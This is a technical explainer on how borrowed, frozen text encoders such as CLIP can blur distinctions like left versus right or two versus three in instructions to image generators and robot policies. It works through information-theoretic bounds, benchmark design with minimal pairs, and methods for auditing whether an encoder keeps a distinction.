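# When the encoder that carries an instruction cannot express the distinction that matters

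## How an instruction reaches a model through a borrowed encoder

A text encoder is a neural network that turns a sentence into numbers, called an embedding, for another network to use. Most image generators and many robot controllers receive human instructions as embeddings. The encoder is usually borrowed. Its makers trained it for some other purpose, such as matching photographs with captions or filling in missing words, and the builders of the new system attach it to their own network. Often they also freeze it, keeping its weights fixed while the rest of the system trains. The encoder and its embedding form the channel that carries the instruction. The reader is the component that takes in the embedding, and it may be a similarity score, an image generator or a robot policy (the part of a robot's software that chooses actions).

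Borrowing an encoder works well enough to have become standard, but if the encoder gives "left" and "right" the same numbers, no later part of the model can distinguish them. The resulting mistakes look much like those of a badly trained policy.

### One instruction, from text to action

Suppose someone tells a robot arm to "put the cup to the left of the plate", and the arm's text encoder comes from CLIP, a pair of encoders for images and text that Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP's tokeniser converts the sentence to lower case, splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 49,152), and adds a marker token at each end. Each token becomes a vector. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, then updates each vector layer by layer, using only that token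 and the ones before it. The end marker comes last, so its vector can use the whole sentence. CLIP keeps only that vector and maps it into a space shared with images.

The robot policy in *RoboMP-DINOv2* (2026) receives its instructions through a frozen CLIP text encoder. The encoder turns the instruction into one vector, which is the policy's only source of information about words such as "left of". The policy scales this vector to length one, passes it through a small trained network and joins the result to the other input features of the time step. A diffusion model then uses the joined features to turn random noise into a sequence of movements.

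A pooled embedding represents a whole input as one vector. Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, list practical reasons for pooling, including fast search over billions of images and training methods that compare tens of thousands of captions at once. A token-level embedding instead has one vector for each token. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Vision, Language, and Action for Efficient Multi-Task Robot Policies*, pad or cut each instruction to 32 tokens and keep the final vector for each token. Their action network uses cross-attention, which means that each layer computes a weight for every token and takes the weighted sum. The network therefore receives separate vectors for "cup", "left" and "plate", each of which already reflects the words around it.

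Many systems fall between the two. The policy in *CIALLO* (2026) takes one vector per token from a frozen encoder and compresses them to four with a trained module. The image generator Imagen receives both a pooled vector and the full token sequence. Pooling does not have to destroy information. Kamath and colleagues trained an encoder specifically to pack each caption into a single vector of 1,024 numbers, and a decoder recovered 92.9% of their test captions word for word. A decoder of the same kind recovered 28.5% from the 768-number vectors of a large CLIP model. The encoder's training objective seems to matter more than the size of the vector.

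### What CLIP's training rewards

Radford and colleagues collected 400 million images with their captions from the internet. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs, with N = 32,768, and computes the cosine similarity of every image with every caption. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length one. Write vᵢ for the scaled embedding of image i and tⱼ for that of caption j. The model's probability that caption j belongs to image i is

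p(j | i) = exp(α vᵢ·tⱼ) / Σₖ exp(α vᵢ·tₖ),

where α is a scale factor that the model learns and that Radford and colleagues capped at 100. The loss is the average of −log p(i | i) over the batch, averaged again with the same quantity computed from captions to images. Lowering it pulls the N true pairs together and pushes the N² − N false ones apart.

For a photograph of a cup to the left of a plate, the true caption has to score higher than 32,767 others. Nearly all of those describe something else, such as a beach or a bicycle, so an encoder can rule them out by registering only "cup" and "plate". The side would matter only if another caption swapped "left" for "right", and a random batch will seldom contain such a caption. The objective therefore allows the encoder to keep the distinction but rewards it very little for doing so.

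### Why builders borrow encoders and freeze them

One reason to borrow a language encoder is that text-only collections are far larger than collections of captioned images, as Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, which presented Imagen. They used a frozen encoder trained on text alone, and found that enlarging it improved the pictures more than enlarging the image generator did. Freezing also saves computation, because a frozen encoder always gives the same output for the same caption, so builders can compute all the embeddings in advance. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024) describes the same practice, which requires a good deal of storage. On a robot, reusing an embedding saves time at every step. Sun and colleagues encode an instruction only when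 it arrives, which cuts each call to the policy from 10.4 to 6.1 milliseconds.

Another concern is that further training may damage the model. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports that after a general vision-language model was trained further on robot data alone, its score on POPE, a test of whether a model can tell which objects are in a picture, fell from 88.87% to 0.04%. Mixing ordinary visual questions into the training data did not prevent the decline.

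*Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), however, reports that a fully frozen vision-language model performs poorly on robots because its representations lack what the task needs. Its remedy is to block the training signal that flows back from the action network and keep training the vision-language model on other data. Results from Sun and colleagues suggest that supporters and critics of freezing may be talking about different parts of the model. Training the vision encoder raised success in simulated kitchens from 32.6% to 55.6%, whereas training the language encoder made little difference (55.1%, against 55.6% frozen). They attribute the small difference to the instructions being short and in ordinary English. Their tests used new paraphrases but no objects, tasks or compositional instructions that were absent from training, so the result is weak evidence about harder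 distinctions.

Borrowing an encoder is common but optional. *Text-to-Image Generative Modeling Without Language Pretraining* (Chandrasegaran, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a separately trained text encoder as still the predominant design for image generators, and puts language pretraining at over 80% of total training computation in representative systems. The paper's own generator learned language only from image captions, and it beat comparable systems with borrowed encoders on image quality. In robotics, *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces the growth of the borrowed component from plain text encoders to large language models, and then to models that learned language and vision jointly. In those last systems the boundary between encoder and reader is less clear, so an analyst has to decide where to draw it.

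### What a collision costs

The encoder e turns the instruction x into an embedding z = e(x). The policy π then draws its action a from the distribution π(a | s, z), where s is the scene, meaning everything the policy takes in besides z. This distribution depends on the instruction only through z.

A collision occurs when two instructions with different meanings receive the same embedding, e(x₁) = e(x₂). Suppose that in scene s the two need incompatible actions: the set A₁ of actions that satisfy "left" shares no member with the set A₂ of actions that satisfy "right". Since s and z are the same in both cases, the policy's distribution over actions is the same too. Let p(A₁) and p(A₂) be the probabilities that this distribution gives to the two sets. They do not overlap, so p(A₁) + p(A₂) ≤ 1. If users give the two instructions equally often, average success is

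½ p(A₁) + ½ p(A₂) ≤ ½.

This derivation does not depend on the policy's design, the amount of training data or the optimiser, so improving them cannot raise the ceiling. The argument applies to whole episodes as well as single actions, provided that the instruction affects the world only through the policy. If one of the two instructions makes up a share q > ½ of the requests, the ceiling is q, and a policy reaches it by always following the more common instruction. If k mutually incompatible instructions share one embedding and are equally frequent, the ceiling is 1/k.

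A policy that cannot distinguish "left of the plate" from "right of the plate" can fail in several ways. It may always go left, scoring 100% on one instruction and 0% on the other, or it may pick a side at random. A policy trained to minimise squared error may do worse than either, because it converges on the average of the demonstrated movements, which is on the plate. Benchmark averages largely hide these failures. If a benchmark has twenty equally frequent instructions and the encoder confuses only one pair, a policy can still score up to 95%.

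Without language input, a policy cannot distinguish one instruction from another. When Sun and colleagues removed that input as a control, the success rate fell from 55.6% to 11.3%. In a scene that allowed several tasks, the policy performed one of them at random.

The data processing inequality generalises the point from exact collisions to partial loss. In words, no computation on a signal can increase the information that the signal carries about something else. Let Y be the distinction itself, with the value "left" or "right", and let capital letters stand for the other quantities when they vary at random. Within a given scene the chain is Y → X → Z → A, and

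I(Y; A | S) ≤ I(Y; Z | S) ≤ I(Y; X | S).

Here I(Y; Z | S) is the conditional mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the embedding reduces uncertainty about the side when the scene is already known. Given the scene, the actions can carry no more information about the side than the embedding does. We condition on the scene because it can reveal the side by itself. If the blue kitchen always came with "left" in the training data, a robot could put the cup on the correct side there without using z.

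### Near-collisions

Different instructions sometimes reach the model as identical inputs, mostly because of how the text is prepared before encoding. CLIP lower-cases its input, so "the Polish cloth" and "the polish cloth" become the same text. In a system that cuts instructions at 32 tokens, two instructions that differ only after that point also become identical. Far more often, the embeddings are different but very close. Habekost, Kashani and colleagues (2026), in *SmoLSTM*, averaged the last-layer vectors of a frozen vision-language model over robot instructions. The cosine similarity was 0.998 between "left plate" and "right plate", and 0.997 between "lift the bowl 3 times" and "5 times". Image embeddings can also be too close, and *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) describes a search for pairs of images with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in a vision-only encoder.

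For a similarity score, closeness sets a definite limit. Let v be the embedding of an image and t₁ and t₂ those of two captions, all of length one. The gap between the two captions' scores on that image is

|v·t₁ − v·t₂| = |v·(t₁ − t₂)| ≤ ‖t₁ − t₂‖ = √(2 − 2 cos θ),

where cos θ is the cosine between the captions. At a cosine of 0.98 the scores can differ by at most √0.04 = 0.2, and at 0.998 by at most about 0.063. Only an image whose embedding points exactly along the difference between the captions would reach the limit, so real gaps are generally smaller.

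Whether a cosine gap of 0.2 is small depends on how the model scales it. CLIP multiplies its cosines by α before turning them into probabilities. With α at its cap of 100, a gap of 0.2 becomes 20, which gives odds of several hundred million to one, and even a gap of 0.01 gives odds of 2.7 to one. A high cosine is therefore a reason to test a pair, but it does not by itself show that the distinction is lost.

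Embeddings can also have high cosines because they all share a large component. For example, the vectors (1, 0.032) and (1, −0.032) have a cosine of 0.998, but subtracting their shared part, (1, 0), leaves vectors that point in opposite directions, with a cosine of −1. This subtraction, called centring, adds no information, but it removes the component that obscured the difference. Habekost and colleagues combined centring with reading an earlier layer and pooling the sentence in eight ordered segments instead of one average. Together, these steps lowered the cosine of a pair that differed in a count from 0.9994 to 0.63. The drop cannot be attributed to centring alone, because the other two steps change what information the channel carries.

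### Lost to whom?

If a deterministic encoder gives two instructions different outputs, however close, it has in principle preserved the difference between them, since a lookup table could map each output back to its instruction. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that decoder-only language models, which process text from left to right, normally give different prompts different outputs. The proof treats the difference between two prompts' final vectors as a smooth function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights so small that random initialisation has zero probability of landing in it. The paper also shows that gradient descent does not move a model into that set. In billions of comparisons across six models, no two prompts produced the same vector. The theorem has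 exceptions, such as quantisation, which rounds numbers to fewer digits and can merge close values.

The theorem guarantees a difference, but not one that a particular reader can exploit. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an intercepted message in cipher. By Shannon's measure it carries full information about the enemy's plans, and to a reader without the key it is worthless. Their replacement measure fixes a family V of prediction rules that the reader is able to apply. Let H_V(Y) be the lowest average log loss that any rule in V achieves when guessing Y blind, and H_V(Y | Z) the lowest when the rule also receives Z. The usable information is

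I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | Z).

With no limit on V, this reduces to ordinary mutual information. With a realistic V, it can be close to zero even when every embedding is distinct, and further processing can raise it, as deciphering a coded message does. The claim that an encoder "cannot express" a distinction is therefore usually about both the encoder and its reader.

Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, measured how much two readers of the same image encoder can differ. They used sets of two photographs and two captions that differed only in "left" and "right", and counted a set as correct only if both photographs got the right caption, which would happen 25% of the time by chance. CLIP's cosine score got 1.9% of the sets right. LLaVA-1.5, a language model that takes its visual input from the same frozen CLIP image encoder, got 93.2%. On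 single photographs CLIP scored 49.0%, about what the collision bound would allow if the two photographs had been indistinguishable, though LLaVA's score shows that it could distinguish them.

However, CLIP's score uses one pooled vector, while LLaVA takes in 576 vectors, one for each patch of the image. When Li and colleagues retrained a version of LLaVA on the pooled vector alone, its result dropped from 68.9% to 8.7%. Much of LLaVA's advantage therefore came from which encoder outputs it received. CLIP's scoring rule, cosine similarity, may also impose limits. Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is CLIP ideal?* that, under their assumptions, no arrangement of unit vectors lets cosine similarity both represent basic content correctly and handle spatial relations.

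### The four questions of an audit

A robot that puts the cup on the wrong side may have failed at any point along this chain, and its behaviour alone does not show where. An audit of the channel therefore starts at the encoder and works outwards.

1. **Does the encoder keep the distinction?** The test is whether e(x₁) and e(x₂) differ, and whether a probe, a small model trained to recover one property from an embedding, can tell "left" from "right" in z. If the two embeddings are identical, the bound of ½ applies and work on the policy is wasted.
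2. **Can the reader read it?** A probe may succeed where a cosine score fails. What counts is the usable information for the family of rules that the actual reader can apply.
3. **Does the reader use it?** Changing the instruction while the scene stays fixed should change the action. It often does not: Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, found robot policies that encoded the newly requested object and still mostly reached for the old one.
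4. **Does the score used for training depend on it?** Some systems learn from a reward that is itself a similarity between an instruction and an image of the outcome. If that reward comes out the same whichever side of the plate the cup is on, training gives the policy no reason to prefer the correct side, even when the policy's own encoder keeps "left" and "right" well apart.

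## Choosing the distinction and building pairs that test it, with left and right as the example

An encoder may blur many distinctions, most of which will never matter to users. To find the ones that matter, an auditor can list the instructions that users will give, change one word in each, and ask whether the correct action changes and how serious a mistake would be. Suppose a household robot receives 1,000 requests a day, 20 of them depend on "left" or "right", and users say the two words equally often. If the two versions of each instruction collide, the ceiling of ½ applies to those 20 requests, and the robot makes at least ten mistakes a day on average. Those mistakes are a nuisance if the robot puts cups on the wrong side of a plate, but an emergency if it puts pans of hot oil on the side where a child is sitting.

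The list of distinctions will usually be too long to test in full, so it helps to know which ones the encoder has probably missed. An encoder trained on captions is most likely to miss distinctions that caption writers seldom mention.

### What caption writers leave out

Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, studied this habit, which linguists call reporting bias, and trace it to the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which speakers try to be relevant and no more specific than the occasion requires. Someone posting a photograph of a game might write "at the game today!" without saying how many spectators there are. Writers have a further reason to avoid "left" and "right", because using them requires picking a viewpoint. Writing "a cat and a dog" avoids that choice and gives neither animal more weight.

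Kamath and colleagues searched four collections of training text. LAION-2B consists of web images with their alt-text, and COCO consists of photographs captioned by paid annotators. The other two are the training sets of the vision-language models LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo. The search terms were "on top of", "under", "left of" and "right of" for spatial relations, "before" and "after" for time, "not" and "n't" for negation, and the numbers from two to ten for counting. The researchers then read 100 hits for each skill in each collection and threw out uses such as "jeans under $25". The table gives the estimated percentage of genuine uses, with the raw percentage of hits in brackets.

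| Training text | Spatial | Counting | Negation | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B | 0.1 (0.3) | 1.7 (8.8) | 0.1 (0.8) | 0.2 (0.9) |
| COCO | 3.7 (3.7) | 10.4 (10.8) | 0.1 (0.2) | 0.1 (0.2) |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 4.7 (5.8) | 6.0 (12.4) | 1.4 (5.2) | 0.6 (1.7) |
| Molmo | 2.2 (3.3) | 16.8 (28.8) | 3.2 (6.0) | 0.3 (2.9) |

By comparison, the word "black" occurs in 3.2% of LAION captions. These estimates are rough, and the true rate for spatial language is probably somewhat higher because the search terms miss phrases such as "the man on the left".

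Models trained on LAION did badly on the skills that appear least often in it. Kamath and colleagues gave five sizes of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, a picture and a choice of captions. The models scored between 26.0% and 30.6% on spatial relations, where chance is 25%, and between 52% and 59% on "before" and "after", where chance is 50%. On negation they scored 11.5% to 13.2%, well below the 25% expected by chance. Three of the four captions in each negation question negated something that was true of the object, so a model that ignores "not" will tend to pick a wrong one. The models did best relative to chance on counting, the most common of the four skills in LAION (43.4% to 64.1%, with chance at 11.1%), although the counting pictures came from LAION.

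To see whether scale would help, the study compared 32 OpenCLIP models of different sizes, trained on 80 million to 2 billion image-caption pairs. More computation steadily reduced errors on ordinary object recognition, but not on spatial or temporal questions. It barely reduced errors on negation, which stayed around 87%. Counting improved, but so slowly that reaching human accuracy would take several orders of magnitude more computation. Adding captions translated from other languages lowered the spatial score from 30.6% to 27.4%, so English speakers do not seem to be unusual in what they omit from captions.

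The title claims more than these results support. LLaVA-1.5 rose from 37.6% to 61.7% on the spatial test when its language model grew from 7 to 13 billion parameters, and Gemini 1.5 Flash, a commercial model from 2024 with undisclosed training data, reached 98.5%. The evidence against relying on scale is strong for contrastive encoders trained on web captions, the kind builders often reuse, but much weaker for vision-language models in general.

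Asking for the missing information did change the captions. Kamath and colleagues had people describe the same 100 photographs under different instructions. With COCO's original wording, 8 captions contained spatial language, 2 contained a negation and 2 referred to before or after. When the instructions asked for all of these, the numbers rose to 14, 52 and 44. Requiring at least 50 words, without asking for anything specific, roughly doubled the share of captions with spatial terms and counts but produced no negations. The effect on a trained model is less certain because the study tested it only for counting. Fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5 on count-rich data raised its score from 49.8% to 54.4%, compared with 50.7% for the same quantity of ordinary data.

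A contrastive encoder may learn nothing about left and right even from a caption that contains "left of". Such words tend to come after the caption has already identified the picture, and the study compares them to a "least significant bit". Putting opposite captions in the same batch would make CLIP's loss depend on the side. At LAION's estimated rate, however, a batch of 32,768 captions would include about 33 with a genuine spatial phrase from the list, so opposites will seldom appear together. Adding more spatial captions to the training data would therefore probably help less than putting each one in the same batch as its opposite.

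### Whose left?

Before writing any test sentences, the auditor has to decide what "left" means. A laptop has a left side of its own, which is on the viewer's right when the screen faces away from the viewer. If a user sits across the table from a robot, the user's left is the robot's right. A plate has no front and so no left side of its own, but "to the left of the plate" can still mean the user's left or the robot's left.

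Image generators mostly treat left and right as the viewer's. *Can Text-to-Image Models Draw from the Right Frame of Reference?* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,200 pairs of prompts, each describing one layout in two ways. One prompt places an object as the camera sees it, and the other places it relative to a reference object that faces in a stated direction, as in "on the dog's left". On average across 22 models, both the placement and the facing direction were correct in 26.5% of pictures for the camera prompts and 15.4% for the object-centred ones. Seedream 5.0 did best on the object-centred prompts, at 44.3%. The reference object faced the correct direction about equally often under both kinds of prompt (35.7% and 34.3%), so the difference came from where the models put the other object.

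The loss was greatest where the two viewpoints conflict. The next table gives the percentage of correct placements for prompts about an object's own left or right.

| Where the object's left falls in the picture | Camera prompt | Object-centred prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Same side as the viewer's left | 66.0 | 60.6 |
| In front, behind, or along another axis | 59.6 | 40.1 |
| Opposite side | 68.5 | 18.8 |

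In the last group, the models put the object on the picture's left for "left" and on its right for "right" in 74.1% of the cases the scorer could judge. The automatic scorer agreed with human annotators 87.1% of the time, and errors of that size could hardly produce a gap of 50 points. The benchmark scores only finished pictures, so its results don't show whether the text encoder or the image generator lost the viewpoint.

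A test that doesn't specify the viewpoint will count some sensible answers as mistakes. If the test uses only scenes where all viewpoints agree, a model that always uses the viewer's left and right will pass even if it can't use any other viewpoint. The instruction should name the viewpoint ("to the left of the laptop, as seen from the camera"), and scenes where the viewpoints conflict need a separate score. For a robot, the user should sit opposite the camera in some trials so that their viewpoints conflict.

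### Swapping one word and balancing the rest

A minimal pair is two inputs that differ only in the distinction being tested. In *ReCLIP*, Subramanian, Merrill and colleagues (2022) built such pairs from computer-drawn scenes of coloured shapes. CLIP had to choose between "a blue sphere to the left of a red cylinder" and the same phrase with "right". Other pairs contrasted "in front of" and "behind". Six versions of CLIP scored between 43.4% and 52.9%, where guessing gives 50%.

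The most useful part of the design is its control, a second set of pairs in which the wrong caption named an object that was not in the scene. The same models scored from 89.8% to 96.3% on these pairs. They could evidently process the drawings and the short captions, so the spatial relation is the likely source of the failure. Without such a control, a score of 50% might only mean that CLIP cannot recognise a computer-drawn sphere.

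Swapping "left" for "right" is not quite enough, because the two sentences then contain different words. An encoder that ignored word order altogether would still give them different embeddings. The auditor should also swap the objects, which produces four sentences about two arrangements:

| | "to the left of" | "to the right of" |
|---|---|---|
| The cup is … the plate | cup on the left | cup on the right |
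| The plate is … the cup | cup on the right | cup on the left |

An encoder that ignores word order gives both sentences in the left-hand column the same embedding, even though they describe opposite arrangements. The sentences on each diagonal mean the same thing, so an image generator should produce the same layout for both. Diagonal pairs of robot instructions are not fully equivalent, because "put the cup to the left of the plate" and "put the plate to the right of the cup" produce the same arrangement but require the robot to move different objects.

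Everything except the side has to be balanced, so each object should appear equally often on the left and on the right, against the same backgrounds and at the same distances. *What's "up" with vision-language models?* (Kamath, Hessel and Chang, 2023) introduced What'sUp, a benchmark whose photographs keep the objects fixed and vary only their relation. If the auditor reports results for "left" and "right" separately, balance also shows whether a model tends to give one answer more often than the other.

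Another weakness of two-way tests is that any disturbance that changes the answer must produce the opposite one. In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) took the position codes that an image encoder attaches to the patches of a picture and mirrored them from left to right, leaving the pixels unchanged. Three vision-language models then gave the answer they give for a truly mirrored picture on 84.3% to 93.2% of left-right questions. But shifting the codes by half the width of the picture also changed most answers. In a fourth model, part of the effect was a tendency to default to "left". Offering "on" and "under" as well, as What'sUp does, separates a reversal from general confusion. In most of the remaining errors, the models gave the same relation whichever of the two objects the question was about, which is another reason to test both the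 cup relative to the plate and the plate relative to the cup.

### Sensitivity and invariance

Swapped pairs show whether a system reacts to a change of meaning. The set also needs paraphrases, such as "on the left-hand side of the plate", because a system may react just as strongly to a change of wording. Liu, Yang and Lei (2026), in *One Word, Different Action*, define the two requirements together. Let a\*(x, s) be the correct action for instruction x in scene s. If x⁺ is a paraphrase of x and x⁻ a version with a different meaning, then

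a\*(x⁺, s) = a\*(x, s) and a\*(x⁻, s) ≠ a\*(x, s).

Invariance is the share of paraphrase pairs for which the system takes the same, correct action both times. Sensitivity is the share of changed pairs for which it takes two different actions, each correct for its instruction. The scene stays fixed throughout, so any change in behaviour must come from the words.

Requiring both answers in a pair to be correct makes a high score hard to get by chance. On a balanced left-right set, a robot that always goes left scores 50% on invariance and 0% on sensitivity. A robot that acts at random also scores low on sensitivity if its encoder gives "left" and "right" the same encoding. It satisfies "left" with some probability p and "right" with probability at most 1 − p, so in two independent runs it satisfies both with probability at most p(1 − p), which never exceeds ¼.

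Liu and colleagues tested their definitions on four language models that chose among actions recorded from a real robot's surroundings. All four were better at keeping a decision than at changing it. The strongest, GLM-5, scored 96.1% on invariance and 84.3% on sensitivity, while Qwen2.5-7B scored 65.7% and 47.1%. The tasks covered prohibitions, exclusions, quantities and order, but not left and right. The models received the scenes as text and read the instructions directly, without a borrowed encoder. Low sensitivity is therefore a reason to check the encoder, but it can have other causes.

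### Shortcuts in the captions and the pictures

Early benchmarks produced their wrong captions by rule, often with absurd results. In ARO, for example, a model must decide whether a picture shows a horse eating grass or grass eating a horse. Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed in *SugarCrepe* that a model can often reject such captions without seeing the picture. They took two text-only models, one that rates plausibility and one that rates grammar, and had each choose the caption it rated higher. These models beat the best of 17 CLIP models on nine of ten benchmark tasks.

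For SugarCrepe, their replacement, ChatGPT wrote fluent wrong captions, people removed any that happened to be true, and a filter discarded examples until neither of two text-only models could tell which captions were correct. But the correct captions could still often be identified without the pictures. In *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025) trained a captioning model that scored 82.4% on SugarCrepe with the pictures withheld at test time, compared with 72.9% for a CLIP model that did see them. The filter had removed the clues that its two text-only models could use. One of those models scored 52.7% on the finished benchmark, but closely related models scored about 68% and a different language model scored 79.5%. Udandarao and colleagues recommend taking right and wrong captions from the same source and matching several captions to several pictures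 at once.

Left and right make this easy, because both arrangements are equally plausible and easy to photograph. If the set contains a picture of each, every caption is correct for one picture and wrong for the other. A model given only the text picks the same caption for both, so its accuracy is exactly 50%, however good it is at judging captions.

The pictures can contain shortcuts too. *PUG* (2023) introduced PUG:SPAR, a set of 43,560 computer-rendered scenes with animals in different positions and textures. Its questions go from easy to hard, starting with the background, then a single animal, then its position, then two animals. This order is a strength because a failure on position is more informative when the model has already named the animals correctly. With one animal in the scene, ten models chose between "left" and "right" with 46.7% to 52.0% accuracy.

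But in the scenes with two textured animals, the one on the left was always blue or grass-covered, and the one on the right was always red or stone. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh pointed out in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) that a model could infer one property from the other. A probe trained on these scenes to find the left-hand animal might only have learned to find the blue one. Their corrected version, PUG:SPARE, assigns textures at random. In their own experiment, which tested the link between animals and textures, the correction lowered a probe's accuracy on image embeddings only from 99% to 95%, even though the number of possible textures rose from four to eight. They had to remove the shortcut to learn that it mattered little there. An easy check for any new set is to train a small classifier to predict the side from everything except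 the relation (colours, object names, backgrounds, camera angles). If the set is balanced, the classifier should get 50% on held-out scenes.

### Three scores and what guessing would earn

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) defined the three now usual ways to score a set of two pictures and two captions. The benchmark has 400 such sets, and the captions in each use the same words in a different order. Let s(C, I) be the model's score for caption C with picture I, where C₀ belongs with I₀ and C₁ with I₁.

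- The **text score** asks for the right caption for each picture: s(C₀, I₀) > s(C₁, I₀) and s(C₁, I₁) > s(C₀, I₁).
- The **image score** asks for the right picture for each caption: s(C₀, I₀) > s(C₀, I₁) and s(C₁, I₁) > s(C₁, I₀).
- The **group score** requires all four inequalities to hold.

With random scores, the text score and the image score are each 25%, because each requires two independent comparisons to be correct. The group score requires both correct pairings to rank above both incorrect ones, which happens in 4 of the 24 possible rankings, or 16.7%.

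On Winoground, CLIP scored 30.75% for text, 10.5% for images and 8% for the group, while people scored 89.5%, 88.5% and 85.5%. A newer encoder, SigLIP 2, got 37.25%, 13.25% and 10.75% in *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025). Scores below chance are a sign of bias, because a model that always scores one picture higher, whatever the caption, gets an image score of zero, which is worse than guessing.

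Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025) argue in *Test-Time Matching* that the group score underestimates models' ability. Suppose that s(C₀, I₀) = 0.30, s(C₁, I₀) = 0.29, s(C₀, I₁) = 0.26 and s(C₁, I₁) = 0.27. The model picks the right caption for each picture, but it scores I₀ higher than I₁ for both captions, so it fails the image and group scores. Zhu and colleagues instead compare the total scores of the two ways to match the captions to the pictures. The correct matching totals 0.57 and the wrong one 0.55, so the model passes. Under this rule, an older SigLIP model's score on Winoground rises from 10.25% to 67%, and GPT-4.1's rises from 69.75% to 91.38%.

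Guessing earns 50% under the new rule, so 67% is a modest result. For an encoder pair scored by dot products, the correct total minus the wrong one equals (t₀ − t₁)·(v₀ − v₁), where t is a caption's embedding and v is a picture's. Any general preference for one picture or one caption cancels out, so the rule tests whether the difference between the captions points the same way as the difference between the pictures. It therefore suits an auditor who wants to know whether the distinction is present at all. It is less informative about a system in use, because a robot receives one instruction in one scene and has no second pair to compare. A system that uses the encoders' score as a reward compares different outcomes for one fixed instruction, and the image score is the closest match to that use.

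### How many pairs

Suppose that each pair yields one choice between two options, so that guessing gives p₀ = 0.5, and the auditor wants to notice if true accuracy is p₁ = 0.6. The usual approximation for the number of pairs is

n = [1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)².

The constant 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The result is (0.980 + 0.412)² / 0.01, or about 194 pairs. Detecting an accuracy of 70% would take 47 pairs, and detecting 55% would take 782.

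The text-pair test in *ReCLIP* had 295 pairs, which passes this threshold. On a test of that size, a model that guesses will score between 44.3% and 55.7% about 95% of the time. One of the six CLIP versions scored 43.4%, just outside that range, but *ReCLIP* reports twelve spatial results in all, and one such score among twelve could easily occur by chance. The other scores don't prove that CLIP captures nothing about spatial relations, since a test of this size would often fail to distinguish a true accuracy of 55% from guessing.

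The formula assumes that the pairs are independent, but ten paraphrases of one sentence are not. If each base pair appears in m versions whose results have a correlation of ρ, the number of items must be multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten versions and a correlation of 0.5, this factor is 5.5, which raises the number of items from 194 to 1,067. Pairs with new objects and scenes therefore add more information than new wordings of the same pair.

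Doing better than guessing is also a low standard for a robot that carries hot pans. To support a claim of at least 95% accuracy, an auditor could run 59 independent trials and accept no mistakes, because a system with a true accuracy of 95% would pass all 59 less than 5% of the time.

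## Testing whether the encoder keeps the distinction, with counting as the example

The robot instructions "bring two cups" and "bring three cups" differ by one word. An auditor can use a balanced set of such pairs to test whether the encoder keeps the difference, without running the robot. The four tests, from least to most demanding, are to compare the tokens, measure the distances between embeddings, train a probe to recover the number, and train a decoder to write out the whole sentence. Only an exact match between the two inputs or their embeddings proves that the number is lost. Any other failure to find it may be the fault of the test, and most of the effort goes into ruling that out.

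### Tokens

The auditor runs both sentences through the system's own text preparation and compares the token lists. If the lists match, the instructions collide and the ceiling of ½ applies. If they differ, the auditor knows only that the number reached the encoder. Some test pairs should be as long as real instructions and have the number near the end, because a long description of the kitchen can push the number past the point where a system cuts off its input.

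The lists also show how the tokeniser splits long numbers. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* that "1,100" may become "1", "," and "100", which leaves no single token with the right magnitude. Splitting is only part of the problem, because most of the 13 text encoders they tested improved only slightly when the numbers were written out as words.

### Distances

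A cosine similarity of 0.998 between "two cups" and "three cups" means little until it is compared with the similarity between paraphrases. The auditor divides the distance between "bring two cups" and "bring three cups" by the distance between "bring two cups" and a rewording, such as "fetch two cups" or "bring 2 cups". A ratio well above 1 means that changing the number moves the embedding further than changing the wording. This check is worth making for CLIP because, according to *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025), its embeddings lie on a thin, off-centre shell, which may make results sensitive to small rewordings that preserve meaning.

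In *Same Layout, Different Count*, Yue and Vance (2026) calculated a ratio of this kind inside the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Replacing "two" with "four" changed the generator's early computations 2.79 times as much as replacing "two" with "2". Replacing "twelve" with "twenty-five" changed them only 1.34 times as much as replacing "twelve" with "12". They measured the generator's response, but the same calculation works on embeddings.

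Deng and colleagues measured distances without using paraphrases. They put every whole number from 1 to 1,000 into the same sentence about a shareholder and compared neighbours, such as 41 and 42. With the encoder Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the cosine similarities clustered near 1, much more tightly than for the bare numbers. They conclude that the context takes up most of the embedding's capacity, but this does not follow. A long shared sentence also gives the embeddings a large shared component, and centring them might reveal that the number is still there.

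Even a low ratio does not prove that the encoder has lost the distinction. Suppose an embedding has two coordinates. The wording sets the first anywhere between 0 and 1, and the number sets the second to 0 for "two" and 0.1 for "three". Two paraphrases can then be ten times as far apart as the two numbers, but a rule that uses only the second coordinate always tells the numbers apart. A search engine that ranks by overall distance would confuse them, but a trained policy might not. A high ratio does not prove that the encoder keeps the distinction either, because an unfamiliar word can move an embedding a long way without conveying a quantity.

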